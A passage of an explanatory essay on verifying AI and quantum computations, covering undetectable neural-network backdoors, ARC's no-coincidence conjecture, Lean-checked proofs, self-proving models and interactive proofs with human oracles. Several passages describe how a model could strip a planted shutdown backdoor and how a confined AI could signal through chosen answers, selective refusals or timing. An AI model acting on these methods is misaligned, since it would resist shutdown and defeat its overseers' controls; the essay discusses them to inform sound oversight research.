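The first construction uses digital signatures. Only the holder of a secret key can sign a message, but anyone can check the signature with a public key. The company adds a checker to the network that treats one part of each input as a message and another part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the checker overrides the network's normal answer. Without the secret key, no efficient algorithm can find even one input on which the altered network and the original differ. The construction works for any network and assumes only that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse. However, someone who reads the weights might notice the checker.

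The second construction stays hidden even from an inspector who has every weight and all the training data. It works on a network with one hidden layer, where each unit multiplies the input by random weights and takes the cosine of the result. Training determines only how much each unit contributes to the final score. The company runs the correct algorithm on the correct data, but draws the random weights so that adding the key to any input shifts the angle in every cosine by about half a turn, which reverses the cosine's sign.

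Suppose two units produce 0.6 and −0.2, and the network multiplies these by 2 and 1 and adds the results to get a score of 1.0. After the company adds the key, the units produce −0.6 and 0.2, so the score is −1.0 and the decision flips. To tell the altered weights from random ones, an inspector would have to solve a continuous version of learning with errors, which is at least as hard as certain lattice problems. Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar construction for another type of unit, based on the difficulty of finding a hidden cluster in a random graph.

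In Mahadev's protocol, the verifier chooses a secret that the prover cannot find, whereas with a backdoor, the model's builder chooses a secret that the inspector cannot find. A fast algorithm for lattice problems would destroy both the verifier's guarantee and the proof that the backdoor stays hidden.

An overseer who builds the model can also hide a backdoor in it. Aaronson imagines developers planting a shutdown command that even the model could not find by examining its own weights. But a backdoor that nobody can find may still be removable. The model could run itself inside a program that intercepts any response to the command, or train a successor without the backdoor.

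The bank can also defeat a backdoor without finding it. It could supply the random numbers for training and demand a proof that the company used them. A proof that the company ran the training algorithm correctly would not be enough, because in the cosine construction the company tampers only with the random numbers. The bank could also average the program's answers over many slightly altered copies of each application. This works if the alterations are larger than the change that the backdoor needs, but a company that expects this defence can design a backdoor that uses larger changes. Further training may not help, because Goldwasser and colleagues show how to rewrite any network, with one extra layer, so that the usual training method leaves it unchanged.

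### How much power the key gives

An undetectable backdoor matters less if outsiders can do the same damage without the key. Many networks have adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to cause a wrong answer. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, note that Goldwasser and colleagues did not analyse whether outsiders could find adversarial examples as strong as those the key provides. In the cosine construction, outsiders can efficiently find stronger ones, so the key gives its owner no special power even though the backdoor may still be undetectable.

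Bogdanov and colleagues designed a different backdoor to fix this. It applies to deep networks that meet three conditions:

- The first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses n input numbers into a smaller number, m.
- The later layers neither magnify nor shrink differences too much.
- The inputs are whole numbers within a limited range.

The trainer picks a secret string z of +1s and −1s, then draws each row of the matrix so that multiplying its entries by those of z and adding the products gives almost zero. For example, the row (0.7, −1.2, 0.4, 0.9) and z = (1, 1, −1, 1) give 0.7 − 1.2 − 0.4 + 0.9 = 0, so adding z to an input does not change that row's result. The network therefore gives nearly the same output for x and x + z, although the two inputs differ in every position. An image-recognition system built this way could treat two different pictures as alike.

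If standard lattice problems are hard, nobody without the key z can efficiently find two inputs whose outputs are nearly as close as the key holder's. The key holder's advantage grows exponentially with n/m. The altered weights are also statistically close to unaltered ones, so even an inspector with unlimited computing power has an advantage of only about √(m/n), ignoring logarithmic factors, in telling them apart. With n = 1,000,000 and m = 100, that is about 1%. Unaltered matrices also contain strings like z, so finding one would not prove that anyone had planted it.

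Large language models do not usually have a fixed random first layer, so the theorem does not cover them. Bogdanov and colleagues cite a 2024 construction that does apply to language models, but it is far from practical and requires even the honest models to contain deliberately scrambled programs.

Backdoors can be hard to find even if nobody has used cryptography to hide them. In *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, Wurm (2026) studied the problem of deciding whether a network has a trigger that works on every input, when the trigger's values come from a finite list. He proved that, for a common type of network, this problem is complete for a class that most theorists believe is harder than NP. This is a worst-case result, so particular networks may still be easy to check.

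### The no-coincidence conjecture

Ordinary training isn't designed to hide anything, so its results might be easier to explain than a deliberately scrambled network. *A computational no-coincidence principle*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), tries to make this hope precise. ARC is a non-profit that looks for mathematical explanations of how neural networks behave. The paper starts from the mathematician Timothy Gowers's proposal that an apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics always has a reason. For example, if 11% of the digits of π were 3s, mathematicians would expect to find out why.

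Aaronson states Christiano's conjecture for a network that takes 2n bits and returns n numbers. An input is called catastrophic if all n numbers are negative. If a random network behaves like a random function, each number is negative half the time, so an input is catastrophic with probability 1/2ⁿ. With 2²ⁿ possible inputs, about 2ⁿ should be catastrophic. For n = 10, about 1,000 of the million or so inputs should be catastrophic, and the chance that none are is about 1 in 10⁴⁴⁵.

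A single catastrophic input would disprove the claim that a particular network has none, but random testing could not prove it. For n = 50, about one in 10¹⁵ inputs to a typical random network is catastrophic, so a billion random tests would have only about a one-in-a-million chance of finding one.

Christiano conjectures that a short certificate can support the claim. More exactly, there is an efficient verifier that reads the network and a certificate, with two properties:

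- For every network with no catastrophic inputs, some certificate makes the verifier accept.
- For 99% of random networks, no certificate does.

ARC first stated the conjecture for reversible circuits, in which every step can be undone. Changing the 99% to 100% in that version would make the conjecture equivalent to NP = coNP, the claim that every problem with short proofs for its "yes" answers also has short proofs for its "no" answers. Most theorists think that claim is false.

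The 1% allowance makes the conjecture more plausible but gives a much weaker guarantee than soundness. The verifier may accept a network that has catastrophic inputs, as long as such mistakes are rare among random networks. A dishonest builder could look for one of these exceptions, so the conjecture would not rule out every way of cheating, even if it is true. This is an inference from the conjecture's definition.

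ARC believes the conjecture mainly because of Gowers' principle. Experiments also offer some support. Eric Neyman, a researcher at ARC, reports that small reversible circuits with the rare property had very obvious structure that explained it. But small circuits have little room for complicated structure, so this is weak evidence about large networks.

Aaronson is sceptical because he suspects that when a network has such an unlikely property, the reason may by default be completely inscrutable. Cryptographers can already build programs whose workings are hard to work out, and he sees no guarantee that unusual networks would be easier to explain.

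ARC thinks the conjecture, if true, probably cannot be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics, because nobody could rule out that some circuit has the property by pure luck. If the conjecture is false, ARC may give up its belief that neural networks are explainable in its sense and change its research direction. Even if the conjecture is true, people may not be able to understand the networks, because ARC wants explanations that a computer can use.

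### Which random networks pose the question

Christiano's question makes sense only for networks that behave like random functions. In *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) showed that whether a network does so depends on its activation function, the formula each unit applies to its input. They proved that, in very wide networks with suitably scaled random weights, the outputs for different inputs become nearly independent exactly when this function is nonlinear and averages zero over a standard bell curve.

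The proof follows the correlation between two inputs from layer to layer. If the correlation is 0 in one layer, then in the next it is

(average of the function)² / (average of its square),

which is 0 only if the function averages zero. The widely used ReLU function replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves positive ones alone. Its average is 1/√(2π), or about 0.4, and the average of its square is 1/2, so the correlation rises from 0 to 1/π, or about 0.32. After two more layers it is about 0.60, and it keeps rising towards 1. A deep random ReLU network therefore treats almost all inputs alike, and a lack of catastrophic inputs would not be a remarkable coincidence.

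When the activation function's average output is zero, the correlation between inputs shrinks towards 0 instead. The S-shaped function tanh has a zero average, as does ReLU with 1/√(2π) subtracted. For most such functions, however, the theorem needs networks whose width grows exponentially with their depth, and it relies on an approximation that ignores some small effects of finite width. The theorem identifies networks for which the conjecture is meaningful but does not settle whether the certificates exist.

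### Watching a model learn

By 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) had accepted that interpreting a finished network may be hopeless in the worst case. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes a plan to watch the whole training process, record each new structure as it forms in the weights, and use these records to estimate how often the model would fail catastrophically. A quantum verifier has no comparable option because it cannot watch the prover's state develop.

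ARC already has an algorithm that estimates the average output of simple networks with random weights more efficiently than testing them on random inputs. Trained networks are harder because the estimate must account for the structure that training adds. ARC's 2026 post acknowledges that ARC does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of such structure, and says that continued failure to find good simple examples "will be a huge red flag". *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, a series by a former ARC researcher, explains why he became sceptical of the programme.

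## Which AI tasks have a specification exact enough to check?

A specification states exactly what counts as a correct answer. In quantum verification, the program is the specification. It lists every gate and the qubits each gate acts on, and the rules of quantum mechanics determine the probability of every output before anyone runs the program.

Suppose a program takes one qubit set to 0 and applies a Hadamard gate twice. The first gate turns the 0 into an equal combination of 0 and 1. The second gate splits each part again, so two paths lead to each output. The two paths to 0 contribute amplitudes of 1/2 and 1/2, which add up to 1. The two paths to 1 contribute 1/2 and −1/2, which cancel. The correct output is therefore 0. With two hundred qubits, nobody can add up all the paths, but the total still has a definite value that a false report from the machine cannot change.

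The protocols check whether the computer ran the program correctly, but not whether the program does what the customer intended. A chemist who leaves an atom out of a simulation will get a verified answer about the wrong molecule.

Most of what people want from an AI has no exact specification like the program given to a quantum computer. Aaronson objects to applying theorems such as IP = PSPACE to AI for this reason. In his 2025 talk, he suggested that formalising "this AI will be nice and will do what I want" might be 90% of the problem.

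The proof of IP = PSPACE shows why the claim being checked must be exact. In the last step, the verifier computes one small value from the formula that expresses the claim and compares it with the prover's last answer. Without a formula, the verifier couldn't make this comparison.

*Provably Safe Artificial General Intelligence via Interactive Proofs* (2021) proposes using such protocols to test the system that controls an AI's behaviour. The method would translate the system's axioms and rules into prime numbers, so that a verifier could check for "safe" behaviour with a chance of deception as low as 2⁻¹⁰⁰. But someone would first have to write the axioms, and if the axioms allowed something harmful, the verifier would approve it however low the chance of deception.

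Some theorists respond to Aaronson's objection by treating human judgement as an oracle that a proof can consult. Another response is to look for AI tasks that already have an exact specification. The clearest examples are in mathematics.

### Mathematics that a computer can check

Lean is a programming language for writing theorems and proofs. Its checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules of logic. A writer can leave a gap by typing the keyword "sorry", or assume something by adding an axiom, so a reader should confirm that the finished proof contains neither. After that, it does not matter who wrote the proof or why. Checking a proof this way requires no hidden tests, separated provers or cryptographic assumptions, though it depends on the checker having no bugs.

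Lean checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but a person has to confirm that the formal statement expresses the intended theorem. Fermat's Last Theorem, for instance, says that xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. Lean's natural numbers include 0. If a translator left out the word "positive", the formal statement would be false, because 0³ + 1³ = 1³. An AI could then disprove it in one line, and Lean would correctly accept the disproof, even though Fermat's Last Theorem is true.

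Reading a theorem's statement is usually far less work than reading its proof. In August 2026, OpenAI published ten results from an internal version of Astra. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, people prepared the manuscripts with the model's help, and the model then formalised each argument in Lean. The manuscripts ran to 249 pages (noze, *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, 2026). A mathematician who only wants to know whether the theorems are true can read their formal statements and the definitions they use, and let Lean check the proofs.

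Lean also does not check whether a result is new or credits earlier work. Scientific American reported that, according to experts, two of the most exciting August results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them.

### Which of the 722 manuscripts did Lean check?

OpenAI's next release was much larger, and much of it had no formal proof. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI announced results from an unreleased model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) counts 722 manuscripts on 372 problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and that 42% of the results came with a complete Lean certificate. That is about 156 results with a certificate and 216 without.

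| Item | What Lean has checked | What people still have to check |
|---|---|---|
| A theorem with a complete Lean certificate | That the formal statement follows from the axioms | Whether the formal statement matches the original problem |
| The written proof published alongside a certificate | Nothing directly | Whether the written argument is correct |
| A result without a complete certificate | At most, parts of the argument | Both the statement and the rest of the proof |

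When Leech and colleagues wrote four days after the release, nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. So the certified results were not fully checked either, but much less checking remained.

The other results needed expert readers from the start. Within a day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. The faulty step would not have passed Lean's check. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, and Leech and colleagues consider such repairs normal in advanced mathematics. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that the MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He was concerned about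 the results that Lean had not verified.

A model's confidence, or its developer's, is a poor substitute for a formal check. In February 2026, OpenAI published attempts at ten research problems from a challenge called First Proof. *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that solutions to such problems are hard to verify without expert review. According to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*, expert feedback suggested that at least five attempts were correct, but one that OpenAI had been confident about was wrong.

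Formalising a proof need not take an AI longer than finding it. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether a smoothly flowing fluid can develop a point where the equations of motion break down. Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI* reports that OpenAI's agents took about 88 hours to find the result and 17 more to formalise and check it.

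### When the checked proof is not the written one

Even a correct formal statement does not show that the written proof beside it is correct. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave Astra a false proof of a true theorem and asked the model to turn it into a Lean proof. The theorem states that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The false proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which gives −1 at x = 0, when the true value is 1. Astra's Lean proof used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), so Lean accepted it even though the written proof was wrong.

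To translate a written proof, the AI drafts a formal version, runs it through the proof checker Lean and revises it until Lean accepts it. No step compares the accepted proof with the written one. If the written proof contains an error, the AI can get a formal proof accepted only by finding a different argument.

Bastounis and colleagues found two such mismatches in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes work. In one, the written paper bounds the size of a function using four extra derivatives of another function, while the Lean version uses five and is therefore weaker. In the other, both the bound and the method of proof differ. Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the written proof is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution to the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs.

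A mismatch doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true, because they can ignore the written paper. It does matter to a mathematician who wants to understand the argument or use one of its intermediate results, because they cannot rely on the certificate for that.

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical writing is, in general, harder than deciding whether a program will ever stop, so no algorithm can translate every text faithfully. This is a worst-case result, and a person may still find it easy to check a three-line theorem. But an overseer cannot rely on a program to translate every text correctly, and so still has to read the translations.

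### Proofs and tests for software

Software can also have an exact specification. For example, the output of a program that sorts a list must be in order, and it must contain the same items as the input, each the same number of times. Programmers can write both requirements in a formal language and prove that the program satisfies them for every list. If they forget the second requirement, a program that always returns an empty list will pass.

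A test suite runs the program on chosen inputs and compares the results with the expected ones. It cannot cover every input, even for simple programs. A program that takes two 64-bit numbers has 2¹²⁸ possible inputs. A computer running a billion tests a second for the age of the universe would cover about a trillionth of them.

*Attention at Absolute Zero* (2026) describes a fault that testing missed and a proof exposed. The paper studies a small block of a neural network that runs in a loop and answers questions by following chains of statements about people. The block learned the task in 23 training runs, and each time a proof showed that it gives the right answer for chains of any length. The proof method rejected all five runs that failed. In one of those five, the block was right on all 3,000 random tests if it ran until it stopped changing. But in use, the model reads the block's answer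 after a set number of loops, and at that point the block gave wrong answers for chains of four or more statements.

The proofs take the block's input as given, so the language model's accuracy in turning text into that input still has to be measured. Most proofs about AI systems would have the same limit, because the specification has to start from something that someone has already written in exact form.

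Most programming tasks for AI start from a description in ordinary English. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 such tasks, each describing a fault or a missing feature in a real program. The AI's change counts as correct if it passes a set of tests. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of these tasks, chosen because models often failed them. The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* that at least 59.4% of the audited tasks had tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. For example, a description may not specify the wording of an error message, while the test accepts only one wording.

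In the language of interactive proofs, these tests lack completeness because they reject correct work. An overseer should worry more about tests that lack soundness, meaning that they accept incorrect work. OpenAI's audit would probably have missed most tests of this second kind because it started from tasks that models failed. The comparison with proof systems and this limit on the audit are inferences.

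### Models that prove their own answers

An AI can also learn to prove its answers to a verifier (*Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation*, 2026). Amit, Goldwasser, Paradise and Rothblum call such an AI a self-proving model. The verifier is a fixed program that people specify by hand, and it questions the model about each answer (*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, 2026).

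The greatest common divisor of two whole numbers is a good example. Suppose a model claims that the largest number dividing both 1,071 and 462 is 21. As proof, it supplies two more numbers, −3 and 7. The verifier checks that 21 divides both numbers and that

1,071 × (−3) + 462 × 7 = 21.

Any number that divides both 1,071 and 462 must also divide the left-hand side, so it must divide 21 and cannot be larger than 21. The verifier does not need to know how the model found its answer, and no false answer can pass.

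The guarantee has two parts that cover different cases:

- Average-case completeness: on inputs drawn from a stated distribution, the model usually gives a correct answer and convinces the verifier.
- Worst-case soundness: for every input, the verifier rejects a wrong answer with high probability, whatever the prover does.

Suppose an ordinary model answers a million questions and gets 95% right. Its user does not know which 50,000 or so answers are wrong. A self-proving model with the same success rate also fails about 50,000 times, but the verifier flags these failures. If the questions change, the self-proving model may fail more often, but the verifier is no more likely to accept a wrong answer.

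The soundness comes entirely from the verifier, so someone still has to design one for each kind of question. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* mentions a related protocol that checks whether a predictive model's probabilities are approximately consistent with each other. Consistency has an exact definition, but consistent forecasts can still be wrong.

### Verifiers that learn

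Prover–verifier training tries to avoid designing a verifier by hand. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (2021) aims to learn the protocol instead. One network, the verifier, earns a reward for reaching the right verdict, and another, the prover, earns a reward for persuading the verifier. If the prover sometimes has to argue for a wrong answer, the verifier has to learn which arguments to trust.

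Researchers hope that training ends in an equilibrium, where neither network can do better by changing its own strategy, and that the verifier's strategy is then a sound proof system. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* describes work on when this happens, including *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024). It also notes that these games have so far mainly been used to train models whose outputs a weaker verifier can check more easily.

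A learned verifier is trained against only some of the possible provers. It may reject all their false arguments and still accept one from a stronger or differently trained prover. Low error on test questions is only an average, and a cheating prover can look for cases the verifier gets wrong. A theorem about equilibria would help only if someone could show that training had reached an equilibrium, and nobody can check this for large networks by searching every possible prover.

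A self-proving model gets its specification from the verifier's program, whereas a learned verifier needs examples with known right answers. Its developers must therefore already be able to judge those examples. Using it on questions that nobody can judge means trusting it to generalise, and whether it does is an empirical question.

### Is checking easier than doing?

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argues that checking work is not in general easier than doing it, although hopes for overseeing stronger AI often rest on the idea that it is. For example, it is easy to write a program that eventually stops, but no algorithm can decide for every program whether it will stop. Producing an object with some property can therefore be much easier than checking whether a given object has it.

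Critics replied that the verifier need not accept arbitrary objects. It can ask for a program together with a proof that the program stops, and reject any program whose proof is too hard to check. Similarly, it is easy to multiply two large primes and hard to tell whether a large number is the product of two primes, but whoever did the multiplication can supply the factors. Quantum verification also requires the prover to do extra work to make its answer checkable, and the verifier rejects answers without that work.

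Wentworth responded that checking becomes hard when a claim covers every possible input and someone may be trying to hide an exception, as with the claim that a program has no security flaws. His critics accepted that such claims are hard to check directly, but argued that people can usually confirm a flaw easily once another AI has pointed it out. People could then have AI systems criticise each other's work.

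However, confirming one flaw does not show that there are no others. A programmer could fix every flaw that an AI reports and never learn whether it left one out. Wentworth adds that people would rarely notice when a flaw is too hard for them to recognise, so a lack of known cases is weak evidence that such cases are rare.

An AI's work is easier to check when the AI can supply a proof that a weak verifier can follow, as it can when proving a theorem in Lean. Nobody has shown that a claim like "this plan contains no hidden danger" has such a proof, and nobody can state the question formally without an exact definition of danger.

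### Asking a confined AI only for provable answers

*Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI?* proposes working within this limit by confining a powerful but untrusted AI and letting out only provably correct answers to formal questions. In the simplest version, people submit a theorem, the AI sends a proof to a checker, and the checker outputs a single bit showing whether the proof is valid. The checker then destroys the proof so the AI cannot use the text to influence anyone.

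But people often want the solution itself, such as the design of a computer chip, and not just proof that one exists. If 1,024 designs satisfy the specification, the AI can send a 10-bit message by choosing among them. To prevent this, the questioners can ask for the first design in alphabetical order among the shortest valid ones, which leaves only one correct answer. They can get it one bit at a time by asking questions such as "Is there a valid design of this length that starts with 0?"

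If the answer to such a question is "no", the AI must also prove that no design of that kind exists. Interactive proofs allow this in principle, because such questions lie in PSPACE. The proposal leaves open how much extra work the prover would need. It could be so much that an AI might quickly find a good chip design and still be unable to prove that no shorter one exists. Only a doubly efficient protocol for the particular problem would help.

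The AI could also refuse to answer questions it can solve. A refusal looks the same as an honest failure, so an AI that could solve 20 problems could choose among 2²⁰, or about a million, patterns of answers and refusals to steer people towards particular questions and plans. The proposal calls this problem potentially fatal. It suggests fixing the list of questions in advance or replacing an AI that seems to be holding back, but neither works well if nobody can predict how hard the questions are. The timing of an answer could also carry a message, which a fixed waiting period would prevent.

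If these problems had solutions, the AI could deliver mathematical proofs, software and hardware that meet formal specifications, and attacks on cryptographic systems. By late 2026, AI systems had already produced many formal proofs and the attack on HAWK. According to the proposal, these tasks are valuable but probably not enough for the "pivotal act" in its title, which is an act that would stop anyone else from building a dangerous AI. Designing molecular machines might be enough, but someone would first have to write an exact specification of the machines and the physics they depend on. A correct answer, such as a working attack on a cryptographic system, could still be harmful.

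The restriction excludes many of the tasks people most want a stronger AI to help with. Whether a medicine is safe depends on facts about the human body that no formal model fully captures. A summary of a legal dispute can be accurate in every sentence and still mislead. An AI could prove that the arithmetic in a business plan is correct, but not that the plan is good, which is a matter of judgement.

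## Do these proofs survive when human judgement is the standard?

No formula defines a good business plan, but a person can read a plan and judge it. Theorists bring such judgements into a proof system by treating the person as an oracle, a black box that anyone can question. The computation to check is then a program that questions the oracle and combines the answers. The correct output is whatever the program would return if the person answered every question, so the prover and the verifier have an exact claim to argue about.

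*How to Avoid Debate* gives the example of an AI that writes long legal contracts. To decide whether a contract is acceptable, a program could ask a lawyer about every passage, but developers who need a verdict on each contract to train the AI cannot pay for that much reading. They want the AI to report what the lawyer would say about every passage, and to convince them that the report is correct while the lawyer answers only a few of the questions. The lawyer is the oracle in this example, but an oracle can also be a database or the web, in which case a question is a look-up.

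A theorem relativises if it remains true when every party has access to the same oracle. IP = PSPACE does not relativise.

### Turning logic into arithmetic

The proof of IP = PSPACE starts by replacing "true" with 1, "false" with 0 and logical formulas with polynomials:

- "not x" becomes 1 − x
- "x and y" becomes xy
- "x or y" becomes 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y)

For 0s and 1s, the arithmetic gives the same results as the logic. But a polynomial also has values at numbers other than 0 and 1, and the verifier uses those values to catch a false claim.

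For example, the formula "x or y" becomes g(x, y) = x + y − xy. The prover claims that three of the four settings of x and y make the formula true, so g should add up to 3 over all four. All arithmetic is modulo the prime 101, which makes the numbers from 0 to 100 a finite field.

1. The prover adds up g over y only and sends the result as a formula in x, which is g(x, 0) + g(x, 1) = x + 1. The verifier puts in 0 and 1, gets 1 and 2, and confirms that they add up to 3.
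2. The verifier picks a random field element for x, say 40. The formula x + 1 gives 41, so the prover must now show that g(40, 0) + g(40, 1) = 41.
3. The prover sends g(40, y) = 40 − 39y. The verifier puts in 0 and 1, gets 40 and 1, and confirms that they add up to 41.
4. The verifier picks a random field element for y, say 7. The prover's formula gives 40 − 273 = −233, which is 70 modulo 101. The verifier then computes g(40, 7) from the original formula, also gets 70, and accepts.

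Suppose the prover had claimed that all four settings work. Sending the correct formula, x + 1, would expose the false claim in step 1, so the prover has to send a different one, such as 2x + 1, which gives 1 + 3 = 4. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so the false formula matches the correct one at no more than one of the 101 choices of x. At x = 40 it gives 81 instead of 41, so the prover has to defend another false number in the next step. The prover's total chance of going undetected is at most 2/101, and a larger prime makes this negligible.

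A formula with n variables has 2ⁿ settings but needs only n such rounds. Problems in PSPACE also contain conditions such as "for every x there is a y", which require products as well as sums and a method for keeping the polynomials short. In the last step, as before, the verifier itself evaluates the original formula at a random point of the field.

### A question nobody can put to a person

Now let x and y stand for two optional clauses in a contract, where 1 means the clause is included and 0 means it is left out. A lawyer's opinion, rather than a formula, decides whether each version is fair. The prover claims that the lawyer would call three of the four versions fair.

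A prover that knows all four opinions can carry out the first three steps as before. In step 4, the verifier needs the value of the lawyer's opinion at x = 40 and y = 7, but the lawyer can judge only the four real versions of the contract, and none of them corresponds to those numbers.

The verifier could calculate the missing value from the real opinions. Write O(x, y) for the lawyer's opinion, with 1 for fair and 0 for unfair. The simplest polynomial that agrees with all four opinions is

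O(0,0)(1 − x)(1 − y) + O(0,1)(1 − x)y + O(1,0)x(1 − y) + O(1,1)xy.

At x = 40 and y = 7, modulo 101, this equals

32 × O(0,0) + 30 × O(0,1) + 63 × O(1,0) + 78 × O(1,1).

None of the four multipliers is zero, so changing any opinion changes the result, and the verifier has to ask for all four opinions. With 30 optional clauses, it would have to ask for more than a billion. Asking the lawyer for a number at (40, 7) instead would not help, because nothing would tie that number to the lawyer's real opinions.

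No other proof of IP = PSPACE can avoid this problem. As Aaronson and colleagues recall, Lance Fortnow and Michael Sipser showed in 1988 that, relative to some oracle, even coNP contains problems with no interactive proof. coNP lies inside PSPACE and consists of the problems whose "no" answers have short proofs. If the lawyer is the oracle, an example of a coNP problem is whether the lawyer would call every version of the contract fair, because a single version the lawyer calls unfair proves that the answer is "no".

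Suppose the lawyer objects to exactly one of the billion versions, chosen at random. A dishonest prover can hide the objection by behaving exactly as an honest prover would if there were none. The verifier can detect this only by asking the lawyer about that one version, and 1,000 questions give it less than a one-in-a-million chance of doing so. A second prover would not help, because it could hide the same objection.

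### A rule of thumb for AI safety

In 2025 the alignment team of the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, used this difficulty to set a rule for theorists. *How to Avoid Debate* quotes the rule: "in order to be relevant to AI safety, an interactive proof result must relativize". The team reasoned that an overseer can ask people questions but cannot write a person down as a formula, and so has no formula to evaluate at a field element. The rule therefore excludes IP = PSPACE.

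The team called the rule a heuristic and allowed for exceptions. The rule applies when the verifier is something like a person, so it doesn't cover self-proving models, whose verifier is an exactly specified program. The team also didn't define a non-relativising result exactly. They accepted that someone might find a use for such a result in AI safety, and thought this could be good news, since methods that do not relativise are often stronger.

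Passing the test is not enough either, because an oracle that both sides can question represents the limits of human understanding but not the limits of the AI's. A proof that relativises can still depend on an honest AI finding the flaw in an argument, and the AI may be unable to find it.

### Quantum programs that contain an oracle

Quantum theorists have a separate reason to ask whether proofs relativise. Aaronson's 25-dollar challenge already included a prize for a negative answer relative to an oracle. In that version of the question, some gates in the quantum program query a black box, which the verifier may also query.

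In April 2026, Aaronson and colleagues went through the known proofs that let a fully classical verifier check a quantum computation without cryptographic assumptions. None of them appears to relativise, for three different reasons:

- The method behind IP = PSPACE needs the oracle's value at field elements, as in the contract example.
- A protocol by Aharonov, Arad and Vidick keeps more of the computation's quantum structure. It turns the program into an energy formula and requires the verifier to calculate the energy of simple states in which the qubits are not entangled. If every qubit is in an equal combination of 0 and 1, the energy depends on the sum of all the oracle's answers, and there are exponentially many.
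- The protocols with entangled provers, including the one by Reichardt and colleagues, test whether the provers correctly perform operations on a few qubits. Nobody knows how to extend these tests to a gate that consults an oracle.

The list leaves out Mahadev's protocol and others that rely on cryptography, which Aaronson and colleagues set aside. It also covers only known proofs, and a relativising interactive proof for BQP may still exist, because nobody has found an oracle that rules it out.

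The strongest evidence against such a proof comes from a 2019 paper by Ran Raz and Avishay Tal. Their result implies that no interactive proof with a constant number of rounds exists for Forrelation, a problem that a quantum computer can solve with very few questions to an oracle. The oracle computes two functions, and the task is to decide whether one is strongly correlated with the Fourier transform of the other. Raz and Tal's method also rules out some proofs whose number of rounds grows with the size of the problem, but not all proofs with polynomially many rounds.

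### A proof that does relativise

Aaronson and colleagues then constructed a proof that works relative to any oracle. It needs two separated provers that share no entanglement, and it is based on an enormous table of the qubits' state after each gate.

The table gives the probability that each bit is 1, given the bits before it. It also gives a phase for each complete string of bits, which in simple cases is a plus or minus sign. A plain list of amplitudes would not be much use to the verifier, because almost all of the 2ⁿ amplitudes might be zero, and a verifier who picked entries at random would probably never see the nonzero ones.

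Suppose the table for two qubits gives a probability of 0.5 that the first bit is 1, and a probability of 0.8 that the second is then 0. The string 10 has probability 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, so its amplitude has size √0.4, or about 0.63. The verifier can draw a random string with the right probability by choosing one bit at a time, which takes n look-ups for n qubits. Calculating the amplitude of any string takes about as many.

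To check a gate, the verifier draws a string from the state after the gate. It looks up that string's amplitude and compares it with the value the gate should have produced from the state before. An ordinary gate on two qubits combines at most four earlier amplitudes, so four calculations are enough. An oracle gate reverses the sign of a string's amplitude if the oracle answers 1 for that string, and leaves the amplitude unchanged if the oracle answers 0. For example, if the oracle answers 1 for the string 10, an amplitude of 0.63 before the gate should become −0.63 after it. The proof relativises because the verifier needs to ask the oracle only one question, about an actual string of bits rather than a field element.

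The verifier can detect errors that would change the final answer without drawing every string. Aaronson and colleagues measure the error at a gate by how far the overlap between the claimed state and the correct one falls below 1. If the error is larger than δ, a random draw reveals a mismatch with probability at least δ²/10. For δ = 0.1, that probability is at least one in 1,000, so 10,000 draws would miss the error with a probability of less than one in 20,000. Errors too small to find this way are also too small to change the final answer, even when they add up over all the gates. Guaranteeing this for a long program takes many draws, because in the published proof the number per gate grows at least as fast as the fourth power of the number of gates.

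The verifier can't receive the whole table, because for 50 qubits it would contain about 10¹⁵ phases for every gate. The two provers instead answer questions about it, and the verifier compares one of the first prover's answers with the second prover's, as in the Magic Square game. The position of each entry depends on the values of earlier ones, so the verifier needs the first prover's answers before it can question the second, and the check takes two rounds.

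The proof has a serious practical limit, because honest provers must know the probabilities and amplitudes to many digits, and a quantum computer cannot read these from its own state. Aaronson and colleagues leave open whether two provers with only the power of BQP could convince a classical verifier without sharing entanglement. They hope that work on relativising proofs will eventually lead to a protocol that a real quantum computer could run without cryptography.

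The paper does not apply its results to AI, so the lesson for oversight is an inference from reading it alongside the UK team's heuristic. The known quantum proofs with a classical verifier and no cryptography rely on a description of every gate. If some of the gates were human judgements, an overseer could not use these proofs as they stand. The two-prover proof shows that checking can still be possible with an oracle, at least when the parts that a random sample misses cannot affect the answer much. In the contract with a billion versions, though, a single version that the sample missed could decide the answer.

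### Why one prover is not always enough

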